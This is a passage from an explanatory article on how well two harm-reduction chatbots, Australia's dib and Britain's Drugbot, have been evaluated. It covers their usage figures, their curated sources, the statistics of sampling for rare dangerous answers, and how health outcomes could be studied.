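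The published results are mostly about use. More than 200 people tested dib, and 97% agreed that it was easy to use, according to the Alcohol and Drug Foundation's *Australian AI chatbot for trusted alcohol and drug information launched* (2025). *Using Artificial Intelligence to improve access to evidence-based alcohol and other drugs*, a conference abstract by Caspi, Claire and colleagues, reports that people spent an average of two minutes 26 seconds with dib, about a minute longer than on the website. The abstract describes analytics that track accuracy but gives no accuracy score. People could find a bot easy to use even if its answers were wrong, and could spend longer with it because its first reply was unclear.

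In a little over a year, dib held more than 47,500 conversations, 53% of them with people aged 18 to 24. Alcohol was the most common topic, with two to three times as many questions as cannabis. A good overall record could therefore come mainly from familiar questions about drinking and be weak evidence of how well dib answers questions about rare drug combinations.

Researchers have begun to evaluate dib's alcohol risk questionnaire. In June 2026 the National Drug Research Institute was recruiting drinkers to complete it, according to Connections' *Using an AI chatbot to measure alcohol risk* (2026). The study could show how well dib measures drinking risk, but not whether its answers about mixing drugs are safe.

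### Drugbot, the British bot

The British charity Cranstoun runs Drugbot, and the technology company Substancy develops it. Substancy started with a version for professionals in 2023, then released an early public version that December. A moderator pinned it in r/Drugs, where members' comments helped shape its language and features.

Drugbot uses several AI models, which TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?* describes as a decision tree. One model sorts the question into a category, such as dosage or how someone takes a drug, and the system then answers from selected sources, including DrugScience, Drugs and Me, PsychonautWiki and Wikipedia. The last two are community-written, so the answers can still include some of what people who use drugs have learned from one another, after volunteers have edited it. DrugScience and Drugs and Me also supplied part of HRIPBench's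 answer key, so a high score on that test would partly reflect Drugbot's ability to find its own sources.

In *Curated, Not Scraped*, Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano of Substancy argue that automatically collected forum text mixes sound advice with jokes, myths and outdated claims, which a chatbot can repeat in a calm, authoritative voice. They add that people who post on a forum haven't agreed to train a commercial system. They have an interest in the argument because they sell the alternative. They would still let software search forums for new slang and unexpected harms, if people checked what it found. That process could have drawn attention to the seizures with lithium and LSD without letting a bot repeat the posters' advice to stop taking lithium.

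Cranstoun and Substancy tested Drugbot with more than 20,000 messages before Cranstoun launched it, and experts reviewed the responses. Cranstoun reports "high levels of accuracy" but gives no figure. Drugbot answered about 20,000 more messages in its first ten months with the charity. A panel of harm reduction experts scores anonymous conversations, but the team hasn't published the scores. The team writes in Drink and Drugs News that it can't read all of the roughly 100 messages Drugbot receives each day, but that the transcripts it does review are "very encouraging".

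As with the Hyperreal posts, a small sample could miss rare but deadly mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, 20,000 messages would produce about 20 dangerous answers. Experts who read 500 randomly chosen answers would have about a 61% chance of seeing none of those (0.999⁵⁰⁰). They would need to read about 3,000 without finding one to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. They could find problems sooner by reading extra conversations about sedatives, unfamiliar drugs and symptoms, and could report those results separately from the random sample.

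The team describes one serious error, in which Drugbot treated swallowing steroids as less harmful than injecting them, as is true of some other drugs, because it didn't account for the risk to the liver. The team instructed it to refuse all questions about steroids and similar drugs until they had added more information and tested it. Refusal was sensible here because the error showed that the bot couldn't yet answer safely. The error also shows that curated sources don't prevent a model from applying a general rule to a drug that is an exception.

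Drugbot's clearest link to users' lives outside the chat is a tool for finding local services, which they had opened 735 times between August and when the team's article came out. The count doesn't show how many users contacted a service or got help. Neither Drugbot's makers nor dib's appear to have published a study of health outcomes. Researchers could measure these outcomes by randomly assigning willing visitors to a bot or to ordinary web pages on the same drugs, then asking a week later what they had taken and whether they had sought help. Deaths would be too rare to compare, but researchers would still have to trace people who didn't reply, because some might have died.
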